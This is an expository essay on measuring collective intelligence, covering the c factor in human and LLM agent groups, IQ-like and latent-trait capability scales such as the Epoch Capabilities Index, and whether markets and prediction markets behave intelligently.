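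The 2021 review also looked at how well c predicts performance on a later task. The average correlation was 0.26, half of what Study 1 found, and the results varied widely between samples. For members' average IQ the correlation was 0.06, but only five samples had measured it, most of them with artificial laboratory tasks. A wider meta-analysis of teams, cited in *High-performing teams*, found a correlation of 0.31 for members' IQ. So you could conclude that c predicts four times as well as IQ or slightly worse, depending on which studies you include. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, mentions successful predictions outside the laboratory, for teams in consulting, the military, software development and online games. An employer would still want to see c and an ordinary IQ test compared on the same teams.

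Group scores and individual IQ have been compared as predictors of other performance in one small sample, the Australian students. Their group score didn't predict how well they ranked survival equipment for an imaginary trip across the moon (r = 0.11). It did predict their grades on real group assignments at university (r = 0.47), but individual IQ predicted those grades almost as well (r = 0.40), and only 30 students supplied any grades.

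### One factor or several

*High-performing teams* favours two factors over one. The groups' scores on Raven's puzzles, brainstorming and the film questions formed a "fluid" factor (the ability to deal with new problems). Their scores on the two vocabulary tests formed a "crystallised" factor (accumulated knowledge). Psychologists have long made the same distinction for individuals.

The evidence for the two-factor model is thin. On a common index of fit where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 and the single-factor model scored 0.69. In the 2010 experiments, the single-factor model scored 0.99 and 0.98. The two-factor model fits better than the single-factor model here, but both fit poorly, and the standard test for comparing them gives a p-value of about 0.07. The researchers also acknowledge that the two factors may belong to the members and not to the groups.

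Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) also move away from the simple picture in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, a much larger analysis that again used 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They now prefer a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model explained the data better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups that had had time to develop ways of thinking together.

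This doesn't refute the c factor. A hierarchy can have a general factor at the top and narrower ones below, which is how many psychologists now describe individual intelligence. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* notes this parallel and predicts that group research will also move away from a single factor. But the good fit of a one-factor model in 2010 and 2021 did not show that one factor was enough. Several models can fit the same correlations, and which fits best depends on which models the analyst tries and how many tasks of each kind the groups have done.

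### What makes a small team able

In the 2010 experiments, cohesion and satisfaction didn't predict c, any more than motivation did. Three other things did:

- Groups scored higher when their members were good at the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which asks people to judge a person's state of mind from a photograph of the eyes (r = 0.26).
- They scored lower when a few people did most of the talking (r = −0.41). Electronic badges recorded the speaking turns, but only in some of the groups.
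- They scored higher when they had more women (r = 0.23), largely because the women did better on the Eyes test.

*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the Eyes test also predicted c in groups that worked online. The test may therefore measure something broader than reading faces, such as a sense of what other people are thinking. Riedl and colleagues again found that the proportion of women predicted performance through social perceptiveness. Their strongest predictor was how the group collaborated, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as about twice as important as individual skill.

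*High-performing teams* found no significant relationship with any of the three. The correlation for the Eyes test was 0.27, practically the same as in 2010, and it wasn't significant because there were only 29 groups, so this result contradicts the earlier one less than it seems to. The other two correlations were in the opposite direction from 2010. Groups with less equal turn-taking did slightly better (r = 0.19) and groups with more women did slightly worse (r = −0.17), but both effects are small enough to be chance.

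Hardly any of this evidence shows how changing a team would affect its performance. Unequal talking could make a team worse, but it could also result from another problem, such as only one member understanding the task. An experiment that randomly assigned some teams to take equal turns would be more convincing than another correlation.

### Teams that include AI

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, repeated the 2010 test with language models. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models released in 2024. Each agent answered a question alone, then received the answers of the agents it was connected to and revised its own over two or three rounds. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, chess moves, programming and writing.

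The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, and the first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance, much more than in human groups. A score based on any four tasks predicted the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three of the tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. Zhou and colleagues then put the 108 groups on an IQ-style scale that compares them only with each other, so a group's score of 110 isn't comparable with a person's IQ of 110.

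The strong factor may come mainly from the members' own abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 individual language models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, groups built from the better models will be too, whether or not they collaborate well. The 108 cases are also not all independent, because every network appears twice, with two and with three rounds of discussion, and its two scores are usually close.

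Even so, organisation made a large difference. One set of five models scored 108 when the strongest was at the centre of the network, connected to all the others, and 87 when a weaker one was there. The best predictor of a group's score was whether its stronger agents had more connections, followed by the members' average ability. Zhou and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters more than individual ability, as Riedl and colleagues did for people. But in a network where every message passes through one agent, a measure of collaboration partly measures that agent's ability.

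The closest evidence on mixed teams is about how well individuals collaborate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's accuracy rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, but skill at solving problems alone was only moderately correlated with skill at working with the AI. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks, such as checking work left by a weaker model. General capability predicted much of the result, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Both findings fit the idea that teamwork is partly a separate skill, but they don't establish that a mixed team has a general ability of its own.

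### From small teams to firms and nations

The human groups in this research had two to six members, who usually worked together for an hour or two, and for five hours at most. Even the AI groups had at most eight agents, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the factor would appear in larger groups. Nobody has done a comparable study of firms or nations. One would be possible in principle, since there are thousands of firms and about 200 countries, but dozens of them would have to attempt the same varied set of tasks.

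Results from small teams are a poor guide to what such a test would find. Equal turn-taking means little in a company where most of the 50,000 employees never meet. Large groups chosen at random would also be almost identical in average ability, because the average IQ of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of less than half a point. Differences in how well those groups performed would have to come from how they were organised or from a few unusual members. Real firms don't hire at random, and countries differ in schooling and wealth, so a general factor among firms or countries could reflect selection, schooling or wealth as easily as any ability to think together.

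## Can an IQ-like scale reach beyond individual humans?

An IQ score expresses a person's rank in a population, so the highest meaningful score depends on the population's size. On a normal curve, the most able of the world's 8.2 billion people would be 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195. A higher score would not correspond to any rank. The maximum scores on real tests are much lower, because no test maker has tested more than a tiny fraction of humanity.

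In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and remarks that we would still have no idea what it could do. By the usual formula, this score is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, a rank of one person in roughly 10^39,000. If one standard deviation is 5.5 puzzles on a 60-puzzle test, the AI would have to solve about 2,300 more puzzles than the average person, which is impossible. Bostrom adds that the AI might just be extremely good at test questions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise warns against inferring broad ability from an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test. We would learn equally little about what an economy could do from a score in the thousands.

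You could rank groups against other groups instead, but there is only one world economy. Even the top-ranked of 200 countries would get an IQ of only about 139.

Cultures pose a further problem because they copy each other. If thirty neighbouring cultures use the same numerals, one may have invented them and the other 29 borrowed them. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. Cultures can still be ranked, but thirty cultures that share their best ideas provide far fewer than thirty independent cases, so a correlation between their results on different tasks may only reflect borrowing.

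### Latent-trait scales

A latent-trait scale places test takers and problems on one line, using only the record of who solved what. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed, a test taker with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The odds of solving a problem are e^(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. If Ann is one unit more able than Bob, her odds are 2.7 times his on every problem, however hard it is. The difference between them doesn't depend on which problems they got or who else took the test.

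That removes both obstacles to ranking, at least on paper. The line has no top, and an economy could be placed on it by testing it on many problems, without other economies for comparison. But someone has to find out how difficult the problems are. If every individual fails at building a jet engine and at building a space station, their failures don't show which is harder. You would need a chain of overlapping test takers, with teams that attempt some of the same problems as individuals, firms that attempt some of the same problems as teams, and so on. Schools do something similar when they link tests for different ages. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, this linking is notoriously unreliable, and children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down depending on the method.

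Groups can also violate the model's main assumption, that whoever is better at one problem is better at all of them. In the earlier example with 60 puzzles, Rasch's formula makes a crowd of 101 voters about 3.5 units more able than one voter on medium puzzles and about 3.5 units less able on misleading ones, so no single θ describes the crowd.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a latent-trait scale to compare AI models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

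expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and α is the benchmark's slope, which Rasch's version leaves out. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on the first and only about 13 on the second.

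The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with IQ. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the record in November 2026 was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Unlike IQs, these scores do not indicate a rank among people.

Because capability has no maximum, the index can keep measuring models after they have mastered a particular benchmark, provided there are harder ones. But by the formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 should score 99.8%, so that benchmark is hardly useful for distinguishing them. A perfect score would be infinitely far up the curve, so Epoch AI records 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this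 choice affects the results. On a Rasch scale, the step from 99.9% to 99.99% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%.

Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of capability is as contested as it is for IQ. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. The essay accepts that Rasch's version has equal steps under strict conditions. But these are equal steps in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and nobody knows how those odds relate to being good at mathematics or anything else.

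*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) comes closest to what a scale for groups would need. It puts nine levels of human test takers, from the average person up to committees of experts, on a similar scale to AI models. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty is right for both. The index therefore uses four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The best models score above every human level, including committees, on scientific knowledge, but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

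The committees' position on these scales is partly an assumption. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score, which was too little data to determine a single answer. So the researchers required a committee to be at least as good as one of its members at every skill. This assumption is questionable, because the large crowds of British teenagers scored below their smartest member. It also means the index can't be evidence that committees are better than individuals, although the size of their advantage is still estimated from the data.

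### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, best known from chess, applies nearly the same formula to opponents instead of problems:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Here S is a player's rating. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Anything that can play can have a rating, whether a person, a program or a crowd that votes on each move.

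Elo ratings also give "twice as good" a precise meaning. If you convert a rating S to a strength of 10^(S/400), zero strength means always losing, and doubling the strength, which takes about 120 points, doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. For games this is close to what people mean by ability, since being good at chess mostly means winning.

Winning odds are a poor measure of ability outside chess. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a hypothetical AI model that outscores another on a coding benchmark 99.9% of the time. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to one, but it might win by only a small margin each time. Chess has a similar problem at the highest level. The best programs never lose to people, so their odds against us are effectively infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better players. They also draw with each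 other so often that tournaments have to start games from lopsided positions to separate them.

An Elo rating also needs opponents. Two firms that bid for the same contracts could get Elo ratings for bidding, but the world economy has no opponent. Most of what we want from it, such as growing enough food, isn't a contest.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence needs neither a population nor an opponent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they give an agent π the score

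Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment is any task that gives the agent observations and rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. A task that takes a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20 bits. The formula doesn't require the agent to be a single creature, so a company with defined inputs and actions qualifies.

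No computer can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a practical test that estimates it. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that argument. The weights are a particular problem for large organisations. Any program that described the materials, suppliers and regulations involved in building an airliner would be enormous, so the task would count for almost nothing. The score would mostly reflect very simple tasks, where an organisation has little advantage over a person.

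In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) gave groups of ten artificial agents a test based on this theory. The agents moved around a grid in which a "good" and an "evil" object followed repeating patterns. Each agent saw only the cells next to it. At each step, it earned 1 point for sharing a cell with the good object or half a point for being next to it, and lost the same amounts for the evil one. A group's score was the average reward per agent per step, over 1,000 rounds of 50 steps. The grids ranged from about 100 to about 900 cells.

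| Agents | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| One simple agent alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten that leave signals for each other | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Ten that follow whoever sees the best reward | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten that pool everything they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One that knows where the good object will go | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Pooling information improved the score by 14% on the smallest grid and made it five times as high on the largest, where an agent on its own rarely finds anything. Of the three ways to organise the group, leaving signals worked best on the small grid and worst on the large one. So even in this toy world, with identical agents and only one kind of task, you can't say how intelligent the group is without specifying the size of the grid.

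The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Because the score is an average per agent, ten agents that ignored each other would score the same as one. The score is therefore a good measure of what cooperation adds, but not of what the group achieves. If the rewards were added up instead, the group that pooled its information on the largest grid would score 50 times as much as a single agent, not five times. Chmait and colleagues don't assume that their test measures general intelligence. They also weight their grids equally, so their test leaves out the controversial part of Legg and Hutter's formula.

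### Person-equivalents

A more down-to-earth measure is the number of average people, working separately, who would match a group's performance on a given task. This has a true zero, and "a thousand people" is easy to understand. Suppose the task needs only one success. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A group that succeeds with probability P is therefore worth

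n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Imagine an aircraft manufacturer with 100,000 employees that attempts three tasks. The probabilities here are invented.

| Task and time limit | One person alone | The company | Person-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new airliner in ten years | 1 in a trillion | 99% | 4.6 trillion |
| Prove a certain theorem in a week | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 6,900 |
| Post a funny reply to a joke in ten minutes | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

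On the airliner task, the company is worth far more people than have ever lived, but on the joke task it is worth half a person, because its press office and lawyers have to review the reply. The airliner figure is hardly a measurement, since nobody knows whether one person's chance of success is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. The figure would be a thousand times larger under the second estimate, and infinite if the chance were zero.

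We would learn almost nothing from a single average of the three. The ordinary mean is 1.5 trillion people, which is just the airliner figure divided by three. The geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes the cube root, is about 250,000, and the median is 6,900. None of these is close to the company's value on more than one of the tasks, and replacing the airliner with a second joke would lower the ordinary mean to about 2,300. An average could be informative if the tasks were a fair sample of something, such as the work that customers pay for, but it would then describe the company's value for that work rather than its general intelligence.

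The result also depends on how you combine the work of the separate people. The crowd of 14 British teenagers scored an IQ of about 115 by voting. The smartest of four random people also has an IQ of about 115 on average, so the crowd matches about four separate people if you count only the best of them. If you let the separate people vote instead, the crowd matches exactly 14, because its own score came from a vote of 14 people.

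Person-equivalents can also make a steady improvement look like an explosion. A group with a 50% chance of solving a problem ten units above the average person on Rasch's scale is worth about 15,000 people on that problem. A group with the same chance on a problem twenty units above is worth about 340 million. You could call the second group twice as far ahead or 22,000 times as good, and both descriptions fit the same results.

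People already disagree about which scale to use for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its capability index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore argues that the index's gentle line and METR's steep curve are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes. METR's measure rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research. Anyone who says that humanity is a million times smarter than a person should likewise explain which scale they are using.

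### What a usable score would need

None of these scales gives a general IQ for a group, but several could support a narrower score. Whoever publishes one has to state the tasks and their weights before seeing the results. Otherwise the choice of tasks can decide which group ranks first. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166, scoring 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A rival with a lower general score had 167 on software. Epoch AI has since revised its method. An organisation's score would probably vary far more with the choice of tasks, since a court and a car factory have less in common than two language models.

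The score also needs a time limit. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies, governments and academic fields are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the retailer can respond only as fast as the employee at the door. The retailer may have planned its security much more cleverly than any employee could, but that took months. A firm could therefore have about the ability of one person when given a minute and of thousands when given a year.

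A resource budget matters for the same reason. It should cover the number of people, their hours, money and equipment, because a group that wins with ten times the budget may be richer without being more able. The same issue arises with AI models because they can use more or less computing time on a question. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats each of a model's settings as a separate test taker, while Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark.

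Finally, the score must predict how the group will do on tasks that weren't used to calculate it. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Information-Theoretic Predictive Model for the Accuracy of AI Agents* that it may be unclear what a good average implies for a task of a particular difficulty. Ranking first on an index also doesn't mean being good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for employees.

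The check would be fairly simple for firms. Researchers could score a hundred firms on half of the tasks and see whether the scores predict results on the other half better than the firms' size, budget and average staff ability do. There is only one world economy, so researchers would have to calculate its score from past problems, write down which new ones it should solve, by when and at what cost, and wait to see whether it does.

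## Is the market economy intelligent?

The world economy determines who gets how much of what without any person or office in charge. In a 2001 speech excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), the economist Peter Boettke credited the market with "social intelligence that no one mind or group of minds could approximate". The argument behind that claim comes from Friedrich Hayek.

### Hayek's argument

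Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one person knows everybody's wants, all the available resources and every way of using them. If someone did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Instead, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek thinks such facts are as useful to society as scientific knowledge, but they soon go out of date. They also can't reach a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

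So the people on the spot should make the decisions. They also need to know a little about the rest of the economy. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin gets scarcer and its price rises. Tin users buy less without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought tin. Hayek adds that even an all-knowing planner would have to attach a number like a price to each resource, to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change.

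Hayek accepts that one mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution. The market's advantage is therefore access to information, not reasoning power. A million brilliant planners without the local facts might do no better than one, so person-equivalents are of little use here. Hayek's claim is also more modest than Boettke's. He writes that people "move in the right direction", admits that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and expects prices to work less well the more rigid they are.

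Lyons and Levin (2024) explicitly treat the economy as a collective intelligence in *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities*. They call the price system its "cognitive glue", meaning roughly whatever lets the members make plans that fit together. In the published version, they argue that the glue of any collective intelligence, in nature or society, must solve the same kind of problem in broadly the same way. Their definition requires only that the whole can solve different problems from its parts. An economy easily meets that standard, but meeting it doesn't show how good the economy is at anything.

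### Traders that bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) measured how well a market works when its traders don't think. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes the study's origins in Sunder's course at Carnegie Mellon University, where students traded in a laboratory market with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had private costs, for example $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second, and each buyer had private values. Nobody could see total supply and demand, which crossed at $82 to $86, but prices quickly settled in the low eighties. When the students wrote programs to trade for them, prices settled in the same range, though less smoothly.

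The students then asked to compete against a program written by their teachers. Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and its value. The program has no memory and doesn't learn, and its only restriction is that it never offers to trade at a loss.

Gode and Sunder filled a market with twelve copies of the random trader and measured its efficiency, the share of the greatest possible total gain that the traders achieve. If a buyer values something at $100 and the seller's cost is $40, trading it creates a gain of $60. The random traders reached about 99%, practically the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found many, but none that changed the result.

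A simple auction shows how random bids can do so well. A seller has one object that is worth nothing to him. One keen buyer values it at $100, and a very large number of others value it less. Everyone bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. Because there are so many others, the highest of their bids is practically equal to their value.

| Value to each of the others | Chance that the keen buyer wins | Average value to the winner | Average value in a lottery |
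|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | $91 | $10 |
| $50 | 50% | $75 | $50 |
| $90 | 10% | $91 | $90 |

If the others value the object at a fraction β of what the keen buyer does, the efficiency is

(1 − β) · 1 + β · β = 1 − β + β²

This is lowest, at 75%, when β = ½. Little is lost because people who hardly want the object rarely win it, and those who often win it want it nearly as much as the keen buyer. No bidder has to think about this. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81% if sellers can also make offers, and is higher still with fewer competing buyers. He concludes that some kinds of intelligence are embedded in market rules.

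Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban on losses isn't a market rule. An auctioneer can stop you from bidding more money than you have, but he can't stop you from overpaying because he doesn't know what the object is worth to you. The ban instead builds some good sense into every trader, and random traders without it did not reach an efficient result.

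They also deny that prices converged in the random market. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.5 with random traders, 1.7 with people, and about 1.7 with a program that learned from past bids and offers. The wider spread matters little for efficiency, because the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller, but it matters a lot for Hayek's argument, because a manufacturer can't plan around a price that jumps from $60 to $110 and back within minutes.

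The result is also fragile. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that everybody makes a fresh random offer after each trade, and reports that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient and that learning helps a great deal. When Sunder and his collaborators connected several markets, random traders did significantly worse than people usually do, according to *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*.

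So good rules can replace most of the traders' intelligence in one simple auction, but less of it in anything more like an economy. Random traders also only trade goods whose costs and values someone else has set. They would never find a cheaper way to make something or invent a new product. But if twelve random number generators barred from trading at a loss can reach 99% efficiency, an efficient market is poor evidence that its traders are clever, or that together they form a clever mind.

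### Orange juice and the *Challenger* disaster

Forecasting is a better test in one respect, because the right answer eventually becomes known. In *Orange Juice and Weather*, Roll (1984) studied futures on frozen concentrated orange juice, which are contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. More than 98% of American production came from the area around Orlando, Florida, where a freeze can ruin the crop. According to the Economics Network, changes in the futures price were linked to later errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for the region. The price therefore contained some information about the weather that the official forecast lacked, although that doesn't make the price a better forecast.

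Roll also found that temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in returns. Critics of efficient markets often cite this as a sign that prices mostly move for no good reason. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003) reply in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* that a fall from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't harm oranges, but a fall from 30 to 25 devastates them. Temperature explained about half of the variation when it was near freezing. Only 4.5% of winter days were that cold, but they accounted for two thirds of the winter's price variation.

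This answer is convincing about the weather but less complete about prices in general. The freezing days and the days in October when the US Department of Agriculture publishes its first crop forecast together account for 41% of all price variation. The other 59% happened on ordinary days. News from Brazil, the largest exporter of oranges, explains part of it, but it is hard to say how much of the rest is noise.

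In 2003, Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin described a more dramatic case. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986. By the end of the day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen by about 12%, while shares in the other three main contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, had fallen by only 2% to 3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed a faulty seal in one of Thiokol's boosters. Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that Thiokol's executives had sold their shares that day, so it remains unclear how the information got into the price.

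With four companies, though, a blind guess would have been right one time in four. People retell this case because the responsible company's shares fell most, and nobody has collected the disasters where a different company's shares did.

### Prediction markets against pooled forecasts

Prediction markets avoid this problem because researchers choose the questions in advance. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The rival method is a prediction poll, which combines the probabilities that people state. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in the Penn Almanac article *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that, according to the theory, markets should "always win".

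In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or polls and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for over- or underconfidence. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

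In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) then compared ordinary forecasters with elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. The comparison used 136 questions and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The last column of the table converts each score into a probability p, using score = 2(1 − p)². A forecaster who gave the true outcome probability p on every yes-or-no question would get that score.

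| Crowd | People | Brier score | Equivalent p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, ordinary forecasters | 404 | 0.215 | 67% |
| Team polls, ordinary forecasters | 430 | 0.203 | 68% |
| Market, elite forecasters | 122 | 0.173 | 71% |
| Team polls, elite forecasters | 139 | 0.156 | 72% |

The elite crowds were about 21% more accurate than the ordinary ones, although they had less than a third as many members. A simple average of the elite's forecasts beat the most sophisticated combination of the ordinary crowds' forecasts. The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be chance. It is also harder to interpret for the elite, because some of them chose whether to join a market or a poll.

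Here the participants mattered more than the rules, which is the opposite of Gode and Sunder's result. I suspect this is because their traders already knew exactly what each unit was worth to them, so the auction only had to sort the traders by those values. Forecasters don't start with the answer, and no rule can extract information that none of them has.

A market can also miss information that its participants have. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders in a prediction market to state their own probabilities. Combining these with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

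AI systems have now caught up with good human forecasting teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is practically a tie (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding weaker members hurt the bots too.

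### Bubbles, pollution and problems nobody pays to solve

Share prices have occasionally been inconsistent with simple arithmetic. In March 2000, during the boom in internet shares, the American company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142. It closed at about $82. At those prices, the rest of 3Com, which had plenty of cash and a working business, was worth minus $60 a share.

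The mispricing was widely known, but it lasted for weeks. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler pointed out in 2003 that betting against Palm required borrowing its shares, which were hard to find and expensive to borrow. People who saw the error therefore had no cheap way to correct it. Defenders of markets can fairly blame these trading arrangements. They can also point to orange juice, where researchers saw irrationality because they had used the wrong model of the weather, but that defence doesn't work for 3Com, because no model is needed to see that the two share prices were inconsistent.

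Pollution is a more serious problem for Hayek's argument, because it arises even when everyone responds to prices exactly as he described. If a tin smelter's smoke makes the neighbours ill and the smelter pays nothing for it, tin is too cheap. Prices spread this mistake through the economy just as they spread useful information, so manufacturers far away use too much tin and cannot tell from the price that anything is wrong.

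Markets also weight people's wants by their money. A disease that mostly kills people who can't afford treatment may attract less research than a minor ailment of the rich. The 99% efficiency in the laboratory has the same limitation, since Sunder's measure covers the total gain and not how it is divided.

The usual reply is that governments can change the rules, for example by taxing the smoke or paying for the missing medicine. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines in poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, and manufacturers went on to supply the vaccines. This is a good argument for using markets, but weaker evidence that the market is intelligent, because governments and a charity had to notice the problem and put a price on solving it. The problems a market ignores should count against its own score, but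 they should count against the score of the whole society only if its governments and charities ignore them too.

### Rational shoppers can add up to an irrational total

Economists proved in the 1970s that total demand in a market needn't behave like any single rational person's, even if every individual is perfectly rational. Yet people often talk about what "the market" wants, as if it were one large person.

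Suppose two shoppers, Clara and David, have $12 each. Clara always buys six pears first and spends the rest on apples, while David buys six apples first and spends the rest on pears.

| | Apples $1, pears $2 | Apples $2, pears $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0 apples, 6 pears | 3 apples, 6 pears |
| David | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 0 pears |
| Together | 6 apples, 9 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

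Two shoppers each have consistent tastes, but together they buy more apples when apples cost more. At each of the two sets of prices they spend $24, although the basket they buy at the other prices would have cost them only $21. A single shopper who did this would be inconsistent, choosing each basket over the other when the other was cheaper.

An economy's excess demand is the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount on offer, at each possible set of prices. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that it can vary with prices in practically any way, as long as no price gets too close to zero and three conditions hold. Small price changes must have small effects, only relative prices can matter, and the value of everything people want to buy must equal the value of what they have to sell. For any such pattern of excess demand, there is a set of rational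 consumers who would produce it, with no more consumers than goods.

An economy may therefore have many sets of prices at which supply equals demand, or its prices may keep adjusting without ever reaching one. In the textbook process, an imaginary auctioneer keeps raising the price of whatever is in short supply. As Sunder notes, Herbert Scarf had already found simple economies in 1960 in which this process never reaches equilibrium.

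Defenders answer that the theorem covers every possible combination of tastes and incomes, including very odd ones like Clara and David's. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that, under certain assumptions about how incomes are distributed, total demand for a good does fall when its price rises.

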